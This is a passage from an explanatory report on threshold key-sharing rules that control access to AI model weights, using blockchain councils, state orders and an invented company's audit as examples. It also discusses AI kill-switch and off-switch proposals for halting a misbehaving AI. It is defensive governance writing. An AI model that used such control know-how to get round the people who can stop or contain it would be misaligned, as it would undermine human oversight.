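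Operators often stop a system themselves, so the keyholders' power to freeze it matters most when the operators do not want to stop. When engineers found a flaw in ZKsync in the summer of 2025, three council members could have frozen the network, but *Incident Report* explains that the developer, Matter Labs, paused part of its own system instead.

### Destroying shares

A group can go further and destroy its shares, which locks the weights for good. The forum post *An AGI kill switch with defined security properties* proposes a safety scheme based on this. The developers would train and run a very capable AI under homomorphic encryption, so that it handled only encrypted data. The key would be split among n custodians, and m of them would have to take part before anyone could send the system a readable question or read its answer. The shares would combine only inside a program disguised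 by a technique called indistinguishability obfuscation, so that nobody saw the whole key. If the system misbehaved, the custodians would destroy enough shares to make a quorum impossible, which means five shares under a 5-of-9 rule.

The post describes no working version, and the limitations it lists include the enormous amount of computation required, the bottleneck of passing every question through a quorum, and the lack of any rule for choosing custodians or recognising bad behaviour. One reply objected that the people reading the decrypted answers would be the weakest point in its security. Another said that a physical switch for the server room, with keys held by several people, would work nearly as well. The author answered that stolen weights would be useless without the key. This is an advantage, but ordinary encryption also protects a stored copy.

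The scheme has other gaps. Nobody can prove that they have destroyed a share, because they may have kept a copy. The post proposes that custodians be anonymous, which makes it hard to check that they come from separate groups. Destroying shares also does not stop copies of the model running elsewhere. According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), shutting down an AI that is confined to data centres is relatively straightforward, but it is doubtful that anyone could do so once it had spread widely to personal computers.

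No rule can stop keyholders from destroying their own shares, and the effect depends on whether the company has another copy of the weights. If the backup is the only copy, a resentful group can destroy the company's most valuable property. If the model is also in live service, destroying the shares removes a backup but the model keeps running. Deliberately destroying shares therefore suits retired models that nobody should ever open again, as long as the company has deleted the live copies.

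### Covering for absent keyholders

The simplest remedy for absence is to appoint deputies within each group. Deputies who hold working shares all the time in effect enlarge the group, giving a conspirator more people to approach. The table adds three deputies to each group of three, using the earlier guesses about dishonesty, absence and groups that act together.

| Each group | Capture, independent | Capture, with blocs | Lockout, independent | Lockout, with group loss |
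|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three members, one must approve | 0.29% | 1.2% | 0.30% | 6.2% |
| Six members, one must approve | 1.9% | 3.9% | 0.0003% | 5.9% |
| Six members, two must approve | 0.004% | 0.22% | 0.02% | 5.9% |

Adding deputies without raising the floor makes capture more than six times as likely when people decide independently. Raising the floor to two makes capture less likely than it was without deputies and still reduces lockout, but the company has to find 18 suitable people. Deputies barely help when a whole group drops out, unless they come from somewhere the same event would not reach, such as a second institution. A company could instead give a deputy a share only when a principal is away. This adds little risk if the rest of the group decides when the deputy takes over, but a lot if an executive can arrange the absence and the handover.

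A company can also choose keyholders in several time zones. With outsiders in London, San Francisco and Singapore, one of them is likely to be awake at any hour. However, the police, courts or intelligence services in each country might put pressure on the keyholder who lives there. Requiring approval from at least two outsiders would force a government to put pressure on people in two countries, but it would also bring back the problem of waking somebody at night.

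Drills show whether emergency procedures work. *ZIP-2 — Security Council Response Time Test-Run* describes a rehearsal of ZKsync's short freeze, which needed signatures from three of the council's 12 members within three hours. The council collected five signatures in 25 minutes, and ten members had checked in within half an hour. The rehearsal also revealed a fault in the website that displayed the signatures.

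The ZKsync Security Council had passed an easy test, but it could count on a quorum for an emergency upgrade only within nine hours (ZKsync Security Council, 2025). Its eight member organisations had agreed to respond within 15 minutes or an hour, but its four individual members had nine hours. An emergency upgrade took nine signatures, so at least one of those individuals had to sign. The council now plans exercises in which signers are missing or the website is down. A company should measure how long it takes to gather the full quorum for its most serious operation.

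Drills can also train people to sign quickly without reading, and a conspirator could disguise a real request as an exercise, so drills should use a key that opens nothing. Some drills could include a request that breaks the company's policy, to count how many keyholders approve it. The count would give the company a first measurement of the capture probability, which is otherwise a guess.

The last remedy is a fallback that accepts a smaller quorum after a delay. Optimism's *Liveness Module* (2026) describes one for shared wallets. A designated fallback owner issues a public challenge, and the wallet's owners must answer with a transaction approved by their normal quorum. If they don't answer in time, the fallback owner gains sole control and restores a working set of owners. Optimism had earlier removed inactive owners one by one, but dishonest owners could prove they were present and still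 block everything else. Under the new design, honest owners can refuse to answer the challenge, which passes control to the fallback owner. This works only if the quorum is more than half of the owners.

A company guarding weights should copy the challenge but not the remedy for obstruction, because an outsider who refuses access may be using the group requirement as intended. Suppose the rule normally requires approval from five people, with at least one from each group. If every member of a group stays silent for 14 days after a notice, the rule could drop the requirement for that group and accept any five people from the other groups. A single reply from the group, even a refusal, would cancel the change.

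It also lets conspirators succeed by silencing a group instead of winning over one of its members. They might send the notice to an old address, shut off company email accounts or wait until the group has no members. The notice should go through channels the company does not run, and a vacancy should stop the waiting period. Publishing the notice would reveal to attackers that the company was short of keyholders, so the company might send it only to all nine keyholders, the board and the institutions that appoint the outsiders.

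Shares alone cannot enforce a delay. Approval software could count the days, or outside institutions could hold a spare copy of each group's part and release it when the notice period ends. Dividing each spare copy between two institutions is safer, because a dishonest institution could otherwise release its copy on the first day.

Emergency procedures also tend to become routine. ZKsync Security Council's *Notice of 2026 Instant Upgrades* (2026) lists five upgrades between January and mid-August that used the emergency procedure, none of them in response to an attack. The council had a sound reason, since a normal vote would have revealed each flaw before engineers had fixed it. But it also decided that publishing full reports on any of the five was not yet safe. At a company, someone other than the people who used the emergency procedure should count the uses and read the reasons.

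### Replacing lost shares

Losses build up if nobody replaces the shares. Suppose each keyholder has a 5 percent chance per year of losing a share permanently, through a broken device or a death. After t years, a given share has gone with probability 1 − 0.95ᵗ. Under the "one from each group" rule, the company is locked out if any group has lost all three of its shares, so

P(lockout) = 1 − (1 − (1 − 0.95ᵗ)³)³

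| Rule | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years | 10 years, replacing lost shares yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One from each group | 0.04% | 3.4% | 18% | 0.4% |
| Any 5 of 9 | 0.003% | 3.3% | 27% | 0.03% |

These figures count only permanent losses, and add to the risk that a keyholder is merely travelling.

Turnover raises the risk of capture, because a director who leaves still knows the directors' part of the key. If each group replaces two members and never changes its part, five current and former members of each group can supply it, and the chance of capture rises from 0.29 to 1.2 percent. Former keyholders may also feel less loyalty than current ones.

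Dealing with a lost share takes four steps.

1. **Detect the loss.** Optimism's *Security Council Safe* gives the aim of its checks as finding any loss of access within a predictable period. Lido's community organisation, Lido DAO, requires signers to report lost or compromised keys promptly, but people may not know, or may be embarrassed to say. A quarterly test in which each keyholder uses their share on a dummy file relies less on candour.

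2. **Reshare the key.** The remaining keyholders issue new shares of the same key without rebuilding it. In the earlier example, the three employees held 22, 29 and 36, and the staff's part was 15, which is 2 × 22 − 29. Employee 3 has lost the 36. Employee 1 splits the 22 along a random line, 22 + 30x, and employee 2 splits the 29 along 29 + 13x. Each new holder doubles the number from employee 1, subtracts the number from employee 2 and keeps the remainder modulo 97.

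| | New holder 1 | New holder 2 | New holder 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From employee 1 | 52 | 82 | 15 |
| From employee 2 | 42 | 55 | 68 |
| New share | 62 | 12 | 59 |

The new shares still give 2 × 62 − 12 = 112, which is 15 modulo 97, but nobody has seen the 15. Combining an old share with a new one gives the wrong value, 2 × 22 − 12 = 32.

3. **Retire the old shares.** The key itself has not changed, so a full set of old shares still opens it. Under a 5-of-9 rule, at least five of the old shares must really be gone. Devices that never reveal their share make this easier to trust than a promise to delete a file.

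4. **Re-encrypt if somebody may have seen enough shares.** Resharing deals with one stolen phone. If a qualified set of shares may have leaked, or somebody may have copied the key while it was whole, the company needs a new key. For a backup of a model still in service, it can encrypt the live copy under the new key and destroy the old backup, without opening anything.

A company often cannot tell a lost device from a stolen one, so it should treat both as stolen. Resharing works slightly differently when all three members of a group hold the same number. In the earlier four-part example, the directors held 10 and the outsiders 50. When a director leaves, the directors can add 20 to their part and the outsiders can subtract 20 from theirs. The total stays the same, and the former director's 10 no longer works with the other parts, as long as the 20 stays secret and the outsiders' old part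 has been destroyed. A guide for blockchain councils, *council best practices*, recommends replacing keys after every change of member and rehearsing the procedure before an incident.

### Who may change the rule

Changing a strict rule is often easier than satisfying it. Suppose opening the weights requires one approval from each group, but two of the three directors can dismiss an outsider and appoint another. The effective quorum is then two directors and one employee, so a chief executive who controls all three can have a friendly outsider appointed and open the weights.

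An amendment should need approval from at least the quorum it would change. Changing a group's membership, or the minimum number of approvals required from it, should also need that group's agreement. A group might use this requirement to protect a bad keyholder, so the institution that appoints the group can keep the power to replace its members, with a delay before a new member's approval counts.

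Secret sharing itself limits who can change the rule. New shares of the key can be made only from old ones, so people who cannot open the weights cannot reshare the key either. But any set of people who can open the weights can also reshare the key among whomever they like, because they could rebuild it. If the company wants changing the rule to be harder than opening the weights, it has to rely on software and contracts.

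Shrinking a group can weaken a safeguard even when the required percentage stays the same. In April 2026, holders of ZKsync's currency approved a proposal by the ZKsync Security Council (2026) to cut the council from 12 members to eight, with about 937 million votes in favour and 15,500 against. The emergency threshold went from nine of 12 to six of eight, both 75 percent, so six people are now enough instead of nine. The chance of falling short of a quorum also rises, from 2.6 to 3.8 percent if each member is out of reach 10 percent of the time.

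The proposal also removed all four individual members, because potential bank customers preferred to deal with organisations. Under the old rule, the eight organisations were one signature short of an emergency quorum, so every emergency upgrade needed an individual's approval. Removing the individuals ended that guarantee. The council didn't hide the change, but a company that relied on the same kind of arithmetic to require outsiders' approval could lose that requirement just as easily.

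Changing the rule can also revive old approvals. Optimism warns that removing the software that delays transactions may make cancelled transactions valid again if their signatures still exist. A company should void every pending approval when it changes its rule.

The administrator account is the most direct way around an amendment rule. Optimism's wallets control their own settings, so no outside account can choose the fallback owner. But add-on programs are not subject to the delay, so each must be safe on its own. Lido fixed its administrator permanently, and its code limits pauses to between five and 60 days. An AI company could set similar limits on freezes and delays. Permanently fixing the administrator is riskier, because the company could not replace one that an attacker had taken over.

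### Backup copies and emergency accounts

Keyholders who fear losing a share will want to copy it. Optimism notes that owners can restore a lost hardware wallet from a passphrase, but that storing the passphrase is a significant risk. If a keyholder keeps a sealed copy in a bank, a thief can steal the share from either place. Depositing copies of all nine shares with the same law firm is much worse, because a burglar or a partner at the firm could then unlock the weights alone. Each group should store its own copies, and no single place should hold copies from every group.

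Backups of the weights need similar care, because if a company keeps an emergency copy under a 2-of-3 rule, any two of the three approvers can get the weights, even if the main copy has a stricter rule.

Companies also commonly keep an emergency administrator account in case the normal login system fails. If the account can change the key service or the computers it runs on, using it should count as an opening. The company can split the account's password between the groups and alert the outsiders whenever somebody logs in. Emergency access can also expire. Lido's *Emergency Brakes* describes a pausing power that three of six committee members could use once, and that lapsed on 1 March 2026 even if unused.

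### Orders from the state

A government may order a company to shut down a model, hand it over or keep certain people away from it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a directive the company received on 12 June 2026 to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models by any foreign national, including foreign nationals among its own employees. The letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Aydoğan Ağlarcı (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*, reports that Anthropic disagreed with the decision but disabled both models for all customers to be sure of complying. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

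The same order would have tested a group quorum in different ways.

| What the state orders | Who must act | Could they comply within hours? |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off customers | The operators, without any keyholder | Yes |
| Freeze exports and new configurations | One group, under a low stopping quorum | Yes, if the group has practised |
| Restart for some customers only | The full quorum, if the change needs a new approved configuration | Probably not, without deputies |
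| Hand over a copy of the weights | The full quorum | Only if every group agrees |

A five-person quorum for stopping would have been hard to gather on a Friday evening, when it was already 10:21pm in London. A freeze that lapsed automatically after 14 days would also have ended while the order was still in force, because the restrictions lasted 18 days. A freeze made to obey an order should stay in place until the order ends, then lift unless a keyholder asks for an ordinary freeze.

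Restoring access took more decisions than stopping it. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the government let a select group of American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 about a week before it lifted the controls entirely. If a quorum had to sign the list of authorised users, the keyholders would have had to meet once for the limited release and again for the full return.

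The wording about foreign nationals raises a harder problem. Keyholders abroad protect against a government that orders everyone under its laws to approve an opening. But if all three outsiders were foreign nationals, a directive like this one might bar them from taking part, and the company could not get the minimum number of outside approvals. A share reveals nothing about the model, but lawyers might well advise that approving an opening counts as access. Including one domestic outsider solves this but gives the government somebody to compel, so the company has to decide whether it is more worried about being locked out or about a forced opening.

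A keyholder's right to refuse an order depends on whom the order names and where the keyholder lives. Directors and employees are usually bound to help the company obey a valid order. An outsider whom the order does not name can probably wait until a court or agency addresses them directly, and may ask for the order in writing and take legal advice before acting. Destroying a share after learning of the order is likely to be an offence in many countries. A contract cannot make an unlawful refusal lawful, but it can protect the fee and seat of a keyholder who pauses to check an order.

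Lawmakers may soon require companies to be able to stop their AI models quickly. *The Law of Stop* describes the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, under which the US homeland security secretary would require companies to be able to stop a model from running, suspend particular accounts and shut the technology down. The secretary could also order proportionate intervention after a serious incident. A rule that lets any one group freeze access fits such a law much better than one that requires every group to agree to a freeze.

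Officials could also stop a model without the company's cooperation. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes chips that run only with a valid licence, and suggests as future work that their use could require approval from several independent parties. New hardware would take years to replace the chips already in service.

A state that can stop a model can use that power as leverage, and so can a group of keyholders. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open question how to secure an off switch against illegitimate power grabs. An order to unlock the weights is more dangerous than an order to stop the model, because heads of state are among the people Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect to misuse very capable AI. A company can make stop orders easy to obey without making it easier for a government to obtain the weights.

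## Checking whether a company's rule does what it claims

An auditor, director or journalist can use seven checks to test a company's claim that its weights "need approval from several independent groups". The order of the checks matters, because people can avoid even a well-written rule by using a copy of the weights that nobody listed.

| Check | Evidence to ask for | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
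| List every copy of the weights | Storage bills, backup schedules, the key service's list of keys | The rule covers every copy and every key | Any copy opens under a weaker rule |
| Write out the qualified sets | The written rule, and the software's answer to every combination of approvers | The two lists match | The software accepts a set that the written rule excludes, or rejects one it allows |
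| Find the smallest qualified set | Contracts, payroll, organisation chart, appointment letters | Its groups answer to different people | One person appoints, pays or manages members of two groups |
| Find the smallest blocking set | The same documents, plus travel and leave records | Every group has spare members, and the board has accepted any veto in writing | One absence stops every request, or somebody has a veto the board did not know about |
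| Test amendments and overrides | Company policy, administrator accounts, an attempted change on a test system | Changing the rule takes at least the quorum it protects | One executive or administrator can change it |
| Read the log | Requests, refusals, signers and response times, plus the key service's own record | Every release of the key matches a request that people had time to read | The key service released the key without a request |
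| Watch a drill | One proper request and one improper request, both unannounced | A quorum assembles in time and refuses the improper request | Nobody answers, or everybody signs |

Companies are most likely to get the list of copies of the weights wrong by accident. An auditor should not rely on the security team's list, which includes only the copies the team knows about. A leading model's weights take up a lot of storage, so a search for very large files will find most forgotten copies, though it can miss a compressed one.

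### A worked example

Tarnwick, an invented AI company, has nine keyholders: three directors who do not work for the company, three employees and three outsiders. The company states that four keyholders, including at least one from each group, must approve any access to its weights.

Tarnwick lists two places that hold its weights, the servers that run the model and a test environment, and the group rule covers both. The auditor compares the list with the storage bills and finds a nightly backup that isn't on it. Any two of six infrastructure engineers can open the backup, and all six work for the same department head. The department head or the chief executive could therefore get the weights without a director or an outsider knowing. This makes Tarnwick's claim false, but the auditor keeps checking the group rule because the company would rely on it once the backup was fixed.

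Each group of three can take part in seven ways, so 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 combinations include all three groups. Of these, 27 contain only three people, which is too few, so 316 should open the weights. The approval software accepts exactly those 316 of the 512 possible combinations. Tarnwick passes, but this shows only that its programmers implemented the rule correctly.

The smallest quorums have four people, and there are 81 of them. Nine of these consist of one director, two employees and the same outsider, a consultant who advises the chief executive for a monthly fee. The chief executive can end the consultant's contract at a month's notice. In those nine quorums, only the director is independent of the chief executive, but the rule was supposed to guarantee two independent people.

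Two of the three employees also share a manager, who could supply half of a quorum by telling both to approve. The auditor, who cannot tell from documents whether the consultant would refuse an improper request, should record the consultant as a member of the chief executive's group.

**Smallest blocking set.** Any whole group can block a request. The chief executive manages all the employees and can therefore veto any request by telling them to refuse, even if the whole board supports it, and nobody had told the board this. The auditor also warns Tarnwick against dropping the consultant without finding a replacement, because the chance that no outsider can be reached would rise from 0.1 to 1 percent, based on the earlier guess about absence.

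**Amendments and overrides.** Tarnwick's policy lets the chief executive appoint and remove the outsiders, so an outsider who refuses a request could be replaced before the next one. An administrator edits the database on a test copy of the approval system to lower the threshold from four to two, and the software accepts the change. The IT department can also issue a new security key in any keyholder's name, including a director's.

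Tarnwick's log shows that its keyholders approved all 26 requests they received in the past year. This is only mild evidence of careless approval, because staff may drop weak requests before the keyholders see them. Even keyholders who refuse one request in ten on average would approve 26 in a row about 6 percent of the time.

The consultant supplied the outside approval 22 times, so in practice the rule relied on one outsider instead of three. In half the cases a quorum formed within three minutes, although the technical description ran to ten pages. The key service's record lists 27 releases of the key, one more than the keyholders approved. An administrator had made the extra release through an emergency account during an outage, without any keyholder knowing.

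In the drill, the auditor sends two requests using a dummy key on a Saturday evening. The proper request takes 19 hours to reach a quorum because no director answers until Sunday afternoon. The improper one asks to send an unencrypted copy to a site that is not on the approved list. The consultant and two employees sign it within an hour, and the first director to read it refuses. One refusal is weak evidence that the directors are careful, but the drill does show that no one else stopped the request.

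### Rewriting Tarnwick's rule

| Clause | Tarnwick's version | Rewritten version |
|---|---|---|
| What the rule covers | "Our model weights" | Every copy of the weights, including backups, training checkpoints and fine-tuned versions, and every key that opens one |
| Number of approvals | Four of nine, at least one from each group | One employee, plus three people from among the directors and outsiders, with at least one of each |
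| Employees | Any three employees | Three employees with no shared manager below the chief executive |
| Outsiders | Anybody the company does not employ | People named by an outside institution, who receive a fixed fee for the term and no other money from the company or its executives |
| Appointments | The chief executive appoints the outsiders | The naming institution replaces them, and a new keyholder's approval counts after 30 days |
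| Amendments | Not mentioned | Any change needs a full quorum and the agreement of the group it affects |
| Software | The security team administers it | A quorum must approve changes to settings, new security keys and use of the emergency account, with an alert to every keyholder |
| Records | The security team keeps the log | Somebody outside management compares the log with the key service's record every month |
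| Drills | Not mentioned | Two a year without notice, each including an improper request |

The new count still needs only four people, but one employee's approval can no longer stand in for a director's or an outsider's. It rules out the 27 quorums that contained two employees and leaves 54. In the earlier notation, the rule is

s ≥ 1, d ≥ 1, o ≥ 1 and d + o ≥ 3.

The next table gives the chance that the chief executive could get the weights opened, assuming all employees obey. It uses the earlier guesses about dishonesty and absence. The third column also allows for the possibility that the directors, or the outsiders, all give in together.

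| Route to the weights | Capture, independent | Capture, with blocs | Lockout |
|---|---|---|---|
| The backup, opened by two engineers | 100% | 100% | 0.006% |
| The old group rule, if the consultant obeys | 14% | 23% | 0.30% |
| The old group rule, with three independent outsiders | 2.0% | 5.2% | 0.30% |
| The rewritten rule | 0.20% | 3.7% | 0.37% |

Replacing the consultant helps more than any other change to the group rule, and it doesn't reduce availability. The new count reduces the risk tenfold if the directors and outsiders each decide independently, but by less than a third if the members of each group might give in together. These changes help only once the same rule also covers the backup.

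The rewritten rule still lets the chief executive veto access. Tarnwick could remove the veto by no longer requiring an employee's approval, but then directors and outsiders could open the weights without approval from anyone who understood the request. A veto can only keep the weights locked, so the board might reasonably accept it, as long as it does so knowingly.

### Who could carry out the checks now

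Six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The controls concern how models behave, such as whether they help with biological threats or hack into other systems. None of the layers covers who may access the weights, so an auditor could complete the work without checking a quorum rule.

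The accord does not prevent a wider audit either. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to hold the board committee's first meeting by the same January date. A director on the committee could ask for those standards to include the seven checks, perhaps alongside RAND's more general security controls. Any director who holds a key should stay out of that review, because it would cover their own conduct.

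The auditor's independence needs checking too. The National Law Review notes that the accord sets no qualifications or independence standards for auditors and does not require anyone to publish the results. It also distinguishes an evaluator hired and paid by the company from one appointed by a government agency. The questions about who appoints, pays and can dismiss a keyholder also apply to the auditor.

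Embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside a company, are better placed to check whether its rule does what it claims. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and said that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR staff have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

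METR appears able to review access rules at Anthropic, though neither account mentions this. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, and a quorum is a security practice. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. That would suit a quorum audit, since METR could publish whether the rule passed without naming the keyholders. Other evaluators have less freedom, and those in the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish.

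OpenAI's arrangement is further from what a quorum audit needs. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's announcement that its first assessments, by four outside organisations, focus on alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use. That focus doesn't include people's access to the weights. One assessor, Apollo Research, can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. This restriction would make it harder to find the smallest qualified set, because an employee's account of pressure from a manager is often the only evidence of it. Mowshowitz argues that the programme falls short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised.

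### What state laws and published frameworks cover

Several companies publish safety frameworks, which explain how they will manage severe risks. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish one and sets fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). The framework must cover how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. The law therefore applies to access rules but does not require a quorum.

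A company that wrote its quorum rule into the framework could, in principle, be fined for breaking it. It is still unclear what would count as a violation, and the risk of a fine gives companies a reason to describe their controls vaguely.

Laws on audits are newer. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that Illinois requires safety audits and that California passed laws in October 2026 creating a process to validate AI auditors. The California process concerns who may act as an auditor, not what an audit must include. The law firm does not specify what Illinois auditors must examine, so a director there should ask the company's lawyers whether the audits cover controls on the weights. Congress is also considering the FRONTIER Act, which would introduce independent third-party evaluation.

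A framework helps in checking a quorum only if its commitments are precise, and Stelling and colleagues found that most are not. They scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. The category that includes measures against model theft had a median of 21 percent, but it also includes safeguards against misuse by customers, so the figure doesn't measure weight security alone.

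Companies often use vague phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" about major decisions, including whether to pause development, and it is not clear who makes the final decision or has a veto. Many promise to develop protections instead of specifying them. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. These scores measure what companies had put in writing by 2025, and a company's practice may be better or worse than its documents.

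A journalist can therefore rarely test a company's claim about its quorum rule from published documents. But the company could publish the quorum formula, the kinds of copy it covers, who appoints each group, who can change the rule and the date of the last drill without identifying any keyholder. If it considers those details too sensitive to publish, it can show them to an embedded evaluator who is free to publish a verdict.
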